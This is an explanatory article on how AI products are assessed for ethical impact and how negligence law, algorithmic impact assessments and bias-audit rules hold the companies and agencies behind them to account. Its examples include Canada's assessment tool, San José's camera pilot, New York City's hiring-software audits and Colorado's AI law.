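# Evaluating the Ethical Impact of AI Products and Holding Negligent Companies and Agencies to Account

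## What ethical evaluation, negligence and accountability mean

Ethical evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) product is the study of whom it could harm or benefit, and how. Employers use AI systems to screen job applicants, welfare offices use them to check claims, carmakers use them to steer cars, and many people confide in chatbots. Engineers, auditors and regulators examine some of these systems before or during use. When a system hurts someone, judges and juries may have to decide, often years later and under rules that predate computers, whether a company or public agency was careless.

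The developer builds an AI system, and the deployer uses it on other people or offers it to them. An employer that licenses résumé-screening software is a deployer. A company that trains a chatbot and also sells subscriptions to it is both. Much of the argument over blame is about which of the two could have prevented a harm, and which knew enough to try to prevent it.

### Assessment, audit and monitoring

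An impact assessment is a structured study of whom a system could harm or benefit, usually carried out by the developer or a purchasing agency before deployment. Environmental planners and privacy officials used such studies long before anyone applied them to AI. Because the assessors work inside the organisation or for it, they can in principle read its design documents and question its engineers, but they seldom have a fixed standard. *Assembling Accountability*, from the research institute Data & Society, compared impact assessments in several fields and found none with a definition of "impact" that AI assessors could simply adopt. Assessors therefore have to choose what to measure, and they can choose badly. For example, a difference in a hiring algorithm's error rates for men and women is an impact, and the harm occurs when a qualified woman doesn't get a job because of it. An assessor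 who starts with whatever metrics are available may report no problems with a harmful system.

An audit is narrower. It checks a system or an organisation against a stated standard, such as a legal limit on unequal selection rates, and requires a finished or nearly finished system. A company's own staff or a paid contractor can audit its product, but only an outsider with no tie to the company is fully independent. Outsiders also tend to get the least access. Many have only black-box access, which means they can send a model inputs and record its outputs. White-box access would let them inspect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) points out that research into a model's inner workings is generally impossible without access to the weights.

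Post-deployment monitoring means collecting evidence of what a system does once people are using it, including reports of incidents. It has no set end point and often no pass mark, so the monitor compares events with what the assessors predicted and what the company promised. The developer's advantage is largest in this kind of evaluation. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log conversations, spot dangerous requests, suspend a user and correct the model. If it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this with the downloaded copies, as Ramakrishnan notes, because they run on other people's machines.

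An AI system can cause harm even when it works correctly. Data & Society's report gives the example of facial recognition. A false match can send an innocent person to jail, and an accuracy test would reveal that weakness. But a perfectly accurate system can frighten people away from a lawful protest, and error rates don't measure that harm. Oduro, Moss and Metcalf (2022), in *Obligations to assess*, observe that engineers have long experience checking error rates and efficiency, whereas newer legislative proposals would have them trace consequences several steps beyond the software.

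### From evaluation to accountability

An evaluation produces information, but whether anyone has to act on it depends on accountability, which the political scientist Mark Bovens described as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgment and possibly impose sanctions. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, draw four questions from this definition: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. Accountability doesn't require blame in the ordinary sense, so a corporate officer may have to answer for a harm she did nothing to cause, because of her position or because her company can pay.

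Suppose an auditor finds that a benefits agency's software wrongly flags disabled claimants twice as often as others, and publishes the finding. If a court can order the agency to stop, or a legislature can summon its director and cut its budget, the audit is a first step toward accountability. If no body can compel the agency to answer, the director can acknowledge the finding and change nothing. Cooper and colleagues count journalists among the possible forums. That seems right insofar as journalists can ask questions, but doubtful beyond that, because a newspaper that embarrasses an agency still cannot make it compensate anyone.

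The forum is one of ten components that Data & Society found in every established kind of impact assessment. Others cover who the assessors are, what the public may read and how injured people obtain redress. None of the AI schemes it looked at dealt adequately with all ten, and it warned that companies have strong economic reasons to keep the whole process in-house. Oduro and colleagues link assessment and accountability more closely, arguing that measuring an "impact" already presupposes that some party is responsible for preventing and repairing harm. An assessment that names no such party is therefore incomplete, even if its measurements are good.

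### The four elements of negligence

Civil courts are the most general forum for harm that has already happened. Tort law, the rules under which injured people sue for compensation, applies to a new technology before any legislature has acted on it. Its central wrong is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care where it is due. The rules set out here are American, and judges made most of them case by case. A plaintiff claiming negligence has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

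A duty of care is usually easy to establish. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), everyone owes reasonable care to the people whom their activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. The duty covers physical injury and property damage far more fully than emotional or purely financial harm. Ramakrishnan imagines a carelessly built AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, and a chatbot that draws a child into sexual conversation and causes severe distress. Under settled doctrine, the developer owes no duty in either case. He wants courts to extend the duty by borrowing from criminal law and the law of intentional torts.

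Breach is the failure to take reasonable care. Under California's standard instruction, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. In a case against an AI company, they would look at what it tested, what it warned of, and why it released the product when it did.

Causation is hard to prove. Suppose a developer skipped a safety test and its model later gave advice that injured someone. The plaintiff must show both that the advice caused the injury and that the developer, had it run the test, would have found the fault and withheld or repaired the model. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, criticizes scholars of AI liability for largely avoiding this issue. Courts sometimes ease the plaintiff's burden. When a company fails to warn of a danger, they often presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*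 (1998), the judge reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain accident, and that accident then happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. A further difficulty, which also arises in the lawsuits about chatbots and suicide, is whether statistics about a population can prove what caused one person's injury.

Damage means an actual injury, so a reckless release that hurts nobody gives nobody a claim. It is also hard to bring a claim for harm that is spread thinly across a society. Van der Merwe and colleagues give election interference as an example.

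### Strict liability and product liability

Under strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove breach. Courts apply it to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area or keeping wild animals, and they are slow to add to it.

Product liability covers commercial sellers of defective products. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* reproduces the definitions in the Restatement, an influential summary of American law. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care, so liability is strict. It has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks and its absence leaves the product not reasonably safe. This test is much closer to negligence. Inadequate instructions or warnings also count as a defect. Some states judge a design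 by what ordinary users expect. For every type of defect, the plaintiff must still prove causation and damage.

Suppose a chatbot recommends a tenfold overdose and the user falls ill. To prove negligence, the user's lawyer needs evidence of what the company tested, knew and decided. To prove a design defect, she needs evidence about the product, for example that the developer could have added a dosage filter at tolerable cost. Under strict liability, the advice and the illness are enough. Whether a chatbot counts as a product is unsettled, and Ramakrishnan found no state court that had clearly resolved the question for software. Even if software does count, product liability would not cover harms that involve no sale, such as those from a model that a company uses only internally or that thieves copy.

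Many scholars would prefer strict liability for AI. One of them, Gabriel Weil, argues that courts in negligence suits examine precautions and so never consider the decision to build a dangerous system that no known precaution makes safe. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing something can itself be careless, as courts have held about drugs too harmful for anyone to take. He also argues that strict liability can fail to deter a firm that a disaster would bankrupt. In his example, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in either of two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion under one plan and $5 trillion under the more profitable one. Under strict liability, the firm loses everything in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer plan. Under negligence, it has a reason to choose that plan because evidence of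 care might persuade a jury to excuse it.

That argument assumes that firms weigh costs and benefits rationally, and it doesn't apply to ordinary injuries that a large company can afford to pay for. For those injuries, Ramakrishnan argues instead that a developer that pays for every harm but collects only part of the benefit will withhold useful functions, such as help with medical diagnosis.

### The Hand formula

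The best-known test of reasonable care comes from a harbour accident. On January 4, 1944, a tug's crew was moving barges in New York when six of the barges broke loose. One, the *Anna C*, struck a tanker. The tanker's propeller tore a hole in the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept the *Anna C* afloat, but its attendant had left 21 hours before the barges broke loose, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

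In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a federal appeals decision, Judge Learned Hand had to say whether the barge's owner had been careless in leaving her unattended. He named three variables: the probability that a vessel will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L, for loss), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Care is lacking when

B < P × L

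Hand introduced the algebra modestly, with the words "Possibly it serves to bring this notion into relief", and put no figures into it. He reasoned that the danger was greater in a crowded harbour where crews were constantly shifting barges, but that an attendant must be able to go ashore at times. He held that it was fair to require someone aboard during the working hours of daylight.

Because software reaches so many people at once, the formula can justify a costly safeguard even when the risk to each user is tiny. For example, a hypothetical chatbot has 100 million users, each with a one in 10 million chance per year of suffering a $10 million harm. A safeguard that would prevent all these harms costs $20 million a year.

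- Expected harms: 100 million × 1/10 million = 10 a year
- Expected loss: 10 × $10 million = $100 million a year
- Burden of the safeguard: $20 million a year

Each user's risk is negligible, an expected loss of one dollar a year, but about ten people a year will be seriously harmed. By Hand's test, a company that leaves out the safeguard is negligent, because the expected losses are five times what the safeguard costs. It would still be negligent if the safeguard stopped only a quarter of the harms, since that would avert $25 million in losses, enough to cover the cost.

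Negligence also depends on the number of users. If the $20 million is a fixed engineering cost, a start-up with one million users faces an expected loss of only $1 million and could reasonably do without the safeguard. At 20 million users, the expected loss equals the cost of the safeguard. A company that grows beyond that point without adding the safeguard can therefore become negligent even if its product has not changed.

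The burden, B, includes lost usefulness as well as money. In an example close to one of Ramakrishnan's, a filter that blocked every mention of suicide would also block a lawyer researching the subject. The calculation does not decide a lawsuit, because each of the ten injured users would still have to prove that the missing safeguard caused her injury.

### Harms without an agreed price

The arithmetic needs a figure for L, the loss, but people don't agree on what figure to put on some ethical harms, such as software ranking women lower or cameras keeping people away from a protest. A company could pick a low figure and call its conduct reasonable. The result also doesn't depend on who bears the loss, so a small inconvenience to millions of customers might outweigh a grave harm to a few.

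This objection can be partly answered. Courts already put a monetary value on death and pain when they award damages, and leaving out a harm because it is hard to price values it at zero. Often nobody needs an exact figure, because a safeguard that takes an afternoon to install is worth having on any reasonable valuation of a serious injury. Jurors can weigh a harm without pricing it, since they are usually told to consider what a reasonably careful person would do, not given a formula. Legislators can also ban a practice without weighing its harm against its benefits, as they do when they forbid employers to reject applicants because of their race. A company then cannot defend the practice by showing that it was profitable.

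The objection still applies to other parts of the lawsuit. If courts recognise no duty to avoid a certain harm, or do not count it as damage, the jury never judges whether the company took enough care. Cooper and colleagues list manipulation and privacy violations among the harms that are not yet legally cognizable.

### Common practice is no full defence

A company may argue that nobody else in its industry took the precaution either. Hand had addressed that defence in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), fifteen years before the barge case. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York lost two of the barges in a gale off New Jersey. A station at Arlington broadcast weather forecasts twice a day, and four other tows had taken shelter. The masters of the two tugs heard no forecast because the only radios aboard were their own private sets, which did not work.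 Only one towing line regularly supplied its tugs with radios.

Hand accepted that reasonable prudence is in most cases common prudence. But he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that "Courts must in the end say what is required". A reliable radio cost little and protected a great deal, so the tugs' owner was liable. Hand did not strictly need to reject custom as the standard, since the industry's practice was uneven and it had no settled custom. In the barge case, he left open whether custom might govern an attendant's absence at night. Common practice is therefore evidence of reasonable care, and sometimes good evidence.

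Falling short of common industry practice counts against a company more than following it counts in the company's favour. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that courts generally treat a failure to meet industry safety standards as a strong sign of negligence, while complying with regulations is typically necessary to escape liability but not sufficient. Only a handful of developers build the most advanced AI, so a company that cites common practice in its defence is citing just a few competitors.

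### Bad actors, many hands and the responsibility gap

A bad actor is an individual who deliberately or recklessly uses a system to do harm. Systemic negligence is carelessness that lies in an organisation's design choices, incentives or missing checks, with no single person clearly at fault. One event can involve both. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a company that releases a powerful model without studying how people might misuse it. A criminal then uses the model to write a computer worm they could not have written without it, and the worm does millions of dollars of damage. The criminal is to blame, and the company may be liable too if such misuse was foreseeable. Courts could well disagree on this, as they have over guns, where some have shielded manufacturers even from foreseeable misuse. Companies have an obvious interest in blaming a harm on a bad actor alone.

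Systemic negligence is harder to establish, partly because of the problem of many hands, the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people each contributed a small part to a harm. The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about this problem among public officials in 1980, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. One firm may gather the data, another train the model and a third adapt it for a hospital, and inside each firm different people write the code and set the deadline. Nissenbaum also described other barriers to accountability, which Cooper and colleagues revisit: developers dismiss bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and software firms keep ownership of their products while disclaiming liability in the terms of service. Blame may also fall on the human operator closest to the harm, as has happened with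 self-driving cars.

When many people contribute to a harm, civil courts can hold an employer liable for what its staff do at work, and they can divide the loss among several parties. In the barge case, the Second Circuit split the cost of the sinking equally among the barge's owner, the tug's owner and the shipping line that had chartered the tug.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the maker or operator of a machine that learns "is in principle not capable of predicting the future machine behaviour" (quoted in Mukherjee and Chang's *Operational Agency*, 2026). If people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control, nobody is responsible for what the machine learns to do, a problem Matthias called a responsibility gap. Mukherjee and Chang believe this gap widens when AI systems launch and direct other AI systems.

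One reply is that a kind of harm can be foreseeable even when the particular act that causes it is not predictable. A dog's owner is careless to leave the gate open, even without knowing whom the dog will bite or when. Ramakrishnan goes further. He argues that a developer that pleads that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour is admitting that it released the model anyway, and so invites punitive damages, an extra sum meant as punishment. He found no AI developer that had tried this defence against a suit over a model's dangerous behaviour. The developers in these suits argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. In 2025 California's legislature barred defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence to civil liability.

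The opacity of AI systems is also less of an obstacle to judging negligence than it seems. Courts judge carmakers by their policies, release decisions and accident rates, and they judge careless drivers without examining their brains. Mukherjee and Chang propose a more systematic approach, in which a court would treat a system's goals, its ability to predict consequences and its safety features as evidence about the people who built, deployed and used it.

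If these replies are right, the gap often exists because nobody was assigned to run a test that could have been run, or because the proof is in the company's files. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that many AI laboratories disclose too little about their testing and governance for outsiders to verify safety claims or establish liability. Ramakrishnan would let a plaintiff reach the jury on a clear malfunction alone, without evidence from inside the company. Even then, a smaller gap would remain, because a company that took every reasonable precaution is not negligent, and the injured person bears the loss unless some form of strict liability applies.

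Lawsuits can also make the shortage of evidence worse. A company that looks for a danger and finds it creates a document that a plaintiff's lawyer can use to prove what it knew, so it may prefer not to look. Ramakrishnan argues that the method of release matters too. If a developer publishes a model's weights, it keeps no logs of use, and the victims of a cyberattack may never be able to prove which model the attackers used. The riskier form of release therefore makes causation harder to prove, though under negligence law the developer also risks a jury finding that publishing the weights was careless. He concludes that liability after the fact is not enough, and that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to check developers' testing before anyone is hurt.

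## Impact assessments before deployment: Canada and San José

Since April 2019, Canada's federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before launching an automated system. The department that wants the system completes the assessment itself, using a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels of impact. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) lists the employment and transportation agencies, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police among the assessment's users.

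### The questions and the four levels

The duty comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that sets administrative rules for federal departments. The directive covers any tool, even a simple statistical model, that makes an administrative decision about a client or helps an official make one, but it exempts systems still being tested. One senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, must answer for the assessment.

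The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that staff fill in at the start of the design phase and again before launch to confirm that their answers fit the system they built. The May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk, covering the reasons for automating, whether the system will keep learning in use, what personal data it needs, and how long its effects on people last. Another 41 questions cover mitigation, including whom the department consulted, whether it keeps an audit trail, and how clients can challenge a decision.

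The risk answers add up to at most 169 points and the mitigation answers to at most 77. A department deducts 15% from its risk score only if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Scores up to 25% mean Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% Level III (high), and above 75% Level IV (very high).

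The level determines how much the department has to do. The main differences in the directive's April 2023 text, some of which may have changed since, were:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Notice and a published description of the system |
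| Final decision | Software may decide | Software may decide | A person must decide | A person must decide |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

Some duties apply at every level. Departments must test for unintended bias before launch, monitor outcomes afterwards and consult their lawyers from the start. If they license proprietary software, they must keep the right to inspect and test it, and to let outside auditors do so. Departments must also publish the final assessment on the government's open-data portal, in English and French.

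### A disability benefit, scored

Suppose a department wants software to approve or refuse applications for a disability benefit when the case is clear, and to pass the rest to staff. The scores in the right-hand column are invented, but the maximums are real.

| Risk area | Maximum | This system |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 13 |
| System | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 8 | 3 |
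| Impact | 52 | 32 |
| Data | 55 | 30 |
| Total | 169 | 95 |

The raw score is 95 out of 169, or 56%, which is Level III. Suppose the department earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, just over 80%.

- Score after the deduction: 95 × 0.85 = 80.75
- As a percentage: 80.75 ÷ 169 = 48%, which is Level II

With 61 mitigation points the department would get no deduction, and the system would stay at Level III. Under the 2023 duties, a person would then have to make every final decision, and the head of the department would have to approve the launch. With one more point, neither requirement would apply, and the software could refuse a disabled applicant on its own.

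The weights have odder effects than the cut-offs, which in any scheme will separate some nearly identical systems. Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department that scores zero on it can still reach 87% and qualify for the deduction. The 20 questions in the impact area, on matters such as rights, health and income, carry fewer points than the questions about data. A system with the worst possible score in the impact area and no other risk points would score 31%, a "moderate" impact.

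The most troubling rule is the Secretariat's instruction that staff who don't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but on risk questions a department that never looked for a danger scores lower than one that looked and found it. Staff can replace guesses with facts in the second assessment, if somebody has gathered the facts by then.

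A published assessment is evidence that staff answered the questions, but it is much harder for outsiders to establish whether they answered accurately or changed the system as a result. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation paper and not an official position, listed peer review, periodic review and the timing of publication among the challenges. If a department publishes an assessment after launch, nobody can use it to object to the system beforehand. Publication does let outsiders see what a department has not had to do. In one assessment published by the Government of Canada, apparently for a machine-learning project in employment insurance, the entries for staff training, continuity planning and approval to operate were all "None".

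If a department ignores the directive, the Treasury Board may impose whatever measures it considers appropriate under the Financial Administration Act. The body that judges the department is therefore part of the same government. Departments must tell clients about any existing way to challenge a decision, but the directive doesn't create a new one.

### San José's street cameras

Residents of San José, California, had a larger role in an assessment. In July 2023, the city council directed staff to study whether object-detection software could automate enforcement of a 72-hour parking limit. The city mounted cameras on a municipal vehicle that drove periodically through one council district. Companies used the images to train computer vision software to find potholes, blocked bike lanes and illegal dumping. They also trained it to find tents and vehicles that people were living in.

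Young and Kneese (2025) recount in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that the city's digital privacy office was already working with a team from Data & Society on a community-based impact assessment. The plan was to let community organisations influence the pilot before the city adopted the technology more widely. The team heard mainly from residents who worked for immigrant rights, and the city approached organisations that represent homeless people.

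Many residents feared that the city would use the software to penalise people living in vehicles rather than help them find housing. They asked whether its purpose was enforcement, public safety or connecting people with services. They also asked whether the city was doing enough about high rents and long waiting lists for shelters, which were part of the reason people were living in vehicles. Testing how accurately the software recognised a lived-in van could not have answered these questions.

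While the assessment was under way, the journalist Todd Feathers described the pilot on the front page of *The Guardian* as the first American attempt to automate the surveillance of homelessness. The reaction was fierce, and one advocacy group in nearby Oakland called the pilot dystopian. City staff told another news outlet that they would reassess the project. The city then dropped lived-in vehicles and encampments from its goals and turned to road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment.

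Young and Kneese write that the article raised many of the same concerns as the residents had, but did more to make the city act. They conclude that impact assessments rarely include a way to compel an organisation to act on the findings, and that organisations often respond more to political backlash and legal liability than to documented concerns. This is one case, told by members of the organisation that ran the assessment, but their conclusion is easier to believe because it is unflattering to their own method. Nobody can know what the city would have done with the finished assessment if the article had not appeared. The assessment did contribute a purpose for the cameras that residents wanted, which the article could not have done.

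The paper recommends that future assessors report directly to senior officials, hold some sessions in public and publish early findings. City staff told the researchers that an earlier, public assessment could have answered some of the concerns in the article. The paper also suggests working with journalists, but acknowledges that an organisation may refuse access to assessors it expects to brief reporters. Assessors usually cannot see a system without the cooperation of its developer or deployer.

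### What 107 assessments at a streaming company found

Companies assess their own products too, usually out of public view. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, 2024) analysed 107 assessments at a large audio-streaming platform operating in more than 180 countries. The teams that built its recommendation, personalisation and subscription systems answered more than two dozen questions about each system, with help from specially trained representatives. The teams had to describe realistic worst cases, any tests for unequal outcomes, and obstacles to further testing. The researchers sorted some of the answers by theme and drew on eight interviews with engineers, product leaders and staff responsible for the programme.

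The teams did record awkward findings. One model compiled an artist's work only if the artist had a minimum number of tracks. Fraud checks could cut off genuine subscribers, and listeners in newer markets could get worse recommendations because the company had less data about them.

The difficulties fell into three groups, and the first was technical. Teams didn't know how to measure fairness, or whether poor performance in some regions came from biased data. Many had no baseline for comparing results and no threshold for acting on them. Without a threshold, a team that measures a disparity between groups of artists has no basis for calling it a problem.

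The second group concerned infrastructure and operations. Some teams had inherited old systems that few people still understood, and others could not get the data they needed for tests. Systems also fed into one another, so a team might trace a problem in its recommendations to another team's model and have little influence over that team's priorities. This is the problem of many hands inside a single company. The form alone can't solve it, because the people who fill it in may lack the authority to fix what they find.

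The third group concerned time and priority. Teams often lacked the engineers to run the recommended tests, and they struggled to put this work ahead of other commitments until the company made it a company-wide priority. If a company asks for an assessment and then gives nobody time to act on it, the failure is closer to systemic negligence than to any engineer's carelessness.

Ashar and colleagues credit the assessments with formal projects that improved search and recommendations, reductions in the data that systems used, and extra safeguards against unintentionally amplifying content. The evidence comes from what the company's own staff wrote and said, and the researchers acknowledge that the assessments didn't directly involve people who may have suffered harm. The study is therefore better evidence of the obstacles well-meaning teams face than of how much harm they prevented or missed.

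### Assessment by the interested party

The main criticism of all such schemes is that whoever writes the assessment has a stake in the result and will measure what is convenient. In 2021, Jacob Metcalf and colleagues warned that assessments could become a formality that leaves out the harm systems do in practice. This can happen without deliberate dishonesty. A Canadian department scores itself and benefits from reaching 62 points. At the streaming company, product teams helped decide which systems were important enough to assess.

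Defenders reply that a self-assessment makes people ask questions while a design is still easy to change, and leaves a record of what they knew. The first claim is fairly well supported. The streaming teams changed products after answering the questions, and San José had another use for its cameras partly because somebody had asked residents early. An outside auditor arriving just before launch would have had more trouble getting either change made.

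The record is less useful if outsiders cannot get it. If a team writes in March that its software may wrongly refuse disabled applicants, and the software does so in October, the note is strong evidence that the harm was foreseeable. But the streaming company's forms were internal, so an injured person would first have to learn that they existed. A company that expects a lawsuit also has a reason to write vaguely or not at all. Voluntary assessment therefore works best for organisations that already want to find their mistakes. For other organisations, a government needs to know which systems are in use and needs a law requiring someone to assess them.

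### New York's list of algorithms

New York City has tried to compile such a list for its own agencies. Local Law 35 requires them to report each year on the algorithmic tools they use in decisions that affect the public. A separate city law on bias audits covers private employers' hiring software. Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026) reports that the 2025 list has 86 tools at 19 agencies, up from 31 at 11 agencies in 2022. Route Fifty's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026) describes entries ranging from decades-old models that match ambulance crews with the nearest hospital to recent versions of ChatGPT.

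The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *LL35* (2026), the city's report on the 2025 list, presents the record number of tools as a sign of greater transparency. That may be right, but agencies may also be using more tools. The total doesn't show which explanation is correct because it includes only the tools agencies chose to report.

State auditors were less satisfied. In 2023, the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, criticised the city's approach to AI as incomplete and ad hoc after an audit of agencies that included the police and the child welfare service. In a follow-up audit dated August 27, 2026, his office found that the city had only "partially implemented" each of the three earlier recommendations, Smart Cities Dive reported. The technology office had not finished writing requirements for approving AI tools or procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias. The city still had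 no agreed definition of AI, so two agencies with the same software could reasonably disagree about whether to report it.

According to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the city also had no complete inventory because it relied on agencies to report their own tools. Its risk assessments were consultative or voluntary, and residents had no formal way to raise a concern. The City Council has passed laws meant to close these gaps by creating an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which would evaluate agencies' tools and handle complaints from the public. The administration was supposed to set up the office by June 2026. In July, City Hall said only that the work was moving ahead and that the budget included six positions.

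### Colorado's duty to assess, repealed before it began

Colorado went further than New York by imposing a duty on private companies as well. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called the Colorado AI Act, required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. High-risk systems were those that helped to make important decisions about people. The European Union has a related duty, the fundamental rights impact assessment.

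The act also gave deployers a reason to look for problems in their systems. It presumed that a deployer had taken reasonable care if the deployer completed an impact assessment, reviewed the system every year, ran a risk-management programme and met several other conditions. The attorney general, who alone could enforce the act, could still try to prove otherwise. The presumption partly answered the worry that a written assessment only helps a company's opponents, since the assessment would also have supported the company's defence.

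No company ever had to comply with Colorado's original AI law, which Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes as "never implemented". Its duties were to start on February 1, 2026. After lawmakers failed to agree on changes in a special session, Governor Jared Polis signed a bill in August 2025 postponing the start to June 30, 2026, as HR Dive reported. On April 27, 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while a legal challenge was pending, according to Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Polis signed a replacement law on May 14.

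The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027. IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* explains that it contains no duty of care and does not require risk-management programmes or impact assessments. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), developers must still give deployers technical documentation, including a system's known limitations, and both must keep compliance records for at least three years. Deployers must tell people when such a system is involved in a decision about matters such as work, housing, loans or health care. After an unfavourable decision, deployers have 30 days to explain the system's role in plain language, and the person can correct false data and request human review.

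These rights may help someone who has lost a job or a loan and suspects the software. But they apply to one refusal at a time, and a pattern of discrimination usually shows only when somebody compares many decisions. The repealed annual review would have required deployers to check the whole system for discrimination. The new law gives individuals no new right to sue, although it sets out how courts should divide fault between developers and deployers in discrimination cases under existing law. Until 2030, if a violation can be corrected, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to do so before going to court.

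The attorney general's office was still writing the detailed rules in autumn 2026. It published a draft on October 6 and scheduled a hearing for October 26. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for at least a year between the final rules and the first obligations. The office had offered only a statement that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. The Chamber objected that this statement doesn't bind the office later. The office's stated focus also leaves out harm caused by carelessness, which isn't intentional.

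## Hiring software: New York's bias audits and the Workday lawsuit

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that screen job applicants with certain kinds of software to get an independent bias audit of it every year and publish the results. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial AI, and unlike Colorado's duty to assess, it is still in force. The law applies only to employers that use the software, but a rejected applicant in California, Derek Mobley, is trying to hold a software maker responsible for its product's effects. He is suing Workday, whose software many employers use to receive and sort applications.

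### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers "automated employment decision tools". These are programs that use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation, and that substantially assist or replace a person's judgement in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined "substantially assist or replace" narrowly in its 2023 rules. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. For example, the law applies if a score makes up 40% of a decision and two interviews make up 30% each, but not if all three count equally.

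The computer must also have helped to choose the inputs or set their weights. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing Work* that this excludes a model whose weights a person set by hand, even if that person meant to discriminate. The law covers the early stages of hiring, such as the first sorting of résumés, but not software that looks for people to invite to apply.

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor can't have helped build, distribute or use the tool, and can't have a job with, or a financial interest in, the employer or the vendor. The city doesn't license or approve auditors. The audit compares the tool's results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. It doesn't cover age or disability.

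The employer must post a summary on its website with the number of applicants in each group, the results and the source of the data. At least ten business days before using such a tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use one and which qualifications the tool will assess. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The notice has to explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

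The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. It adds that the law doesn't make clear whether the fine applies per system, per applicant or per job posting, so employers can't easily work out what breaking the law would cost.

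### The impact ratio

The main figure in every audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job and the software selects 200 of the men and 150 of the women, the impact ratio for women is 15% divided by 20%, or 0.75.

- Selection rate for men: 200 ÷ 1,000 = 0.20
- Selection rate for women: 150 ÷ 1,000 = 0.15
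- Impact ratio for women: 0.15 ÷ 0.20 = 0.75

Employment lawyers usually compare this figure with 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination, generally treats a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. This is only a rule of thumb, so a court can find discrimination when the ratio is above 0.8 or accept an employer's explanation when it is lower.

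The rule belongs to the law of disparate impact, under which a hiring practice can be illegal if it disadvantages one group more than others, even if nobody intended that. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it measures what the job requires. Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that this test suits software as well as it suited older screening methods. A plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness, as in a negligence case, but liability isn't fully strict, because the employer can still justify the practice.

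Local Law 144 sets no passing score, and according to the department's guidance, it doesn't require employers to take any particular action, whatever the audit finds. The employer in the example could publish its result of 0.75 and keep using the software without breaking this law. Other discrimination laws still apply, but a different agency or a rejected applicant would have to invoke them.

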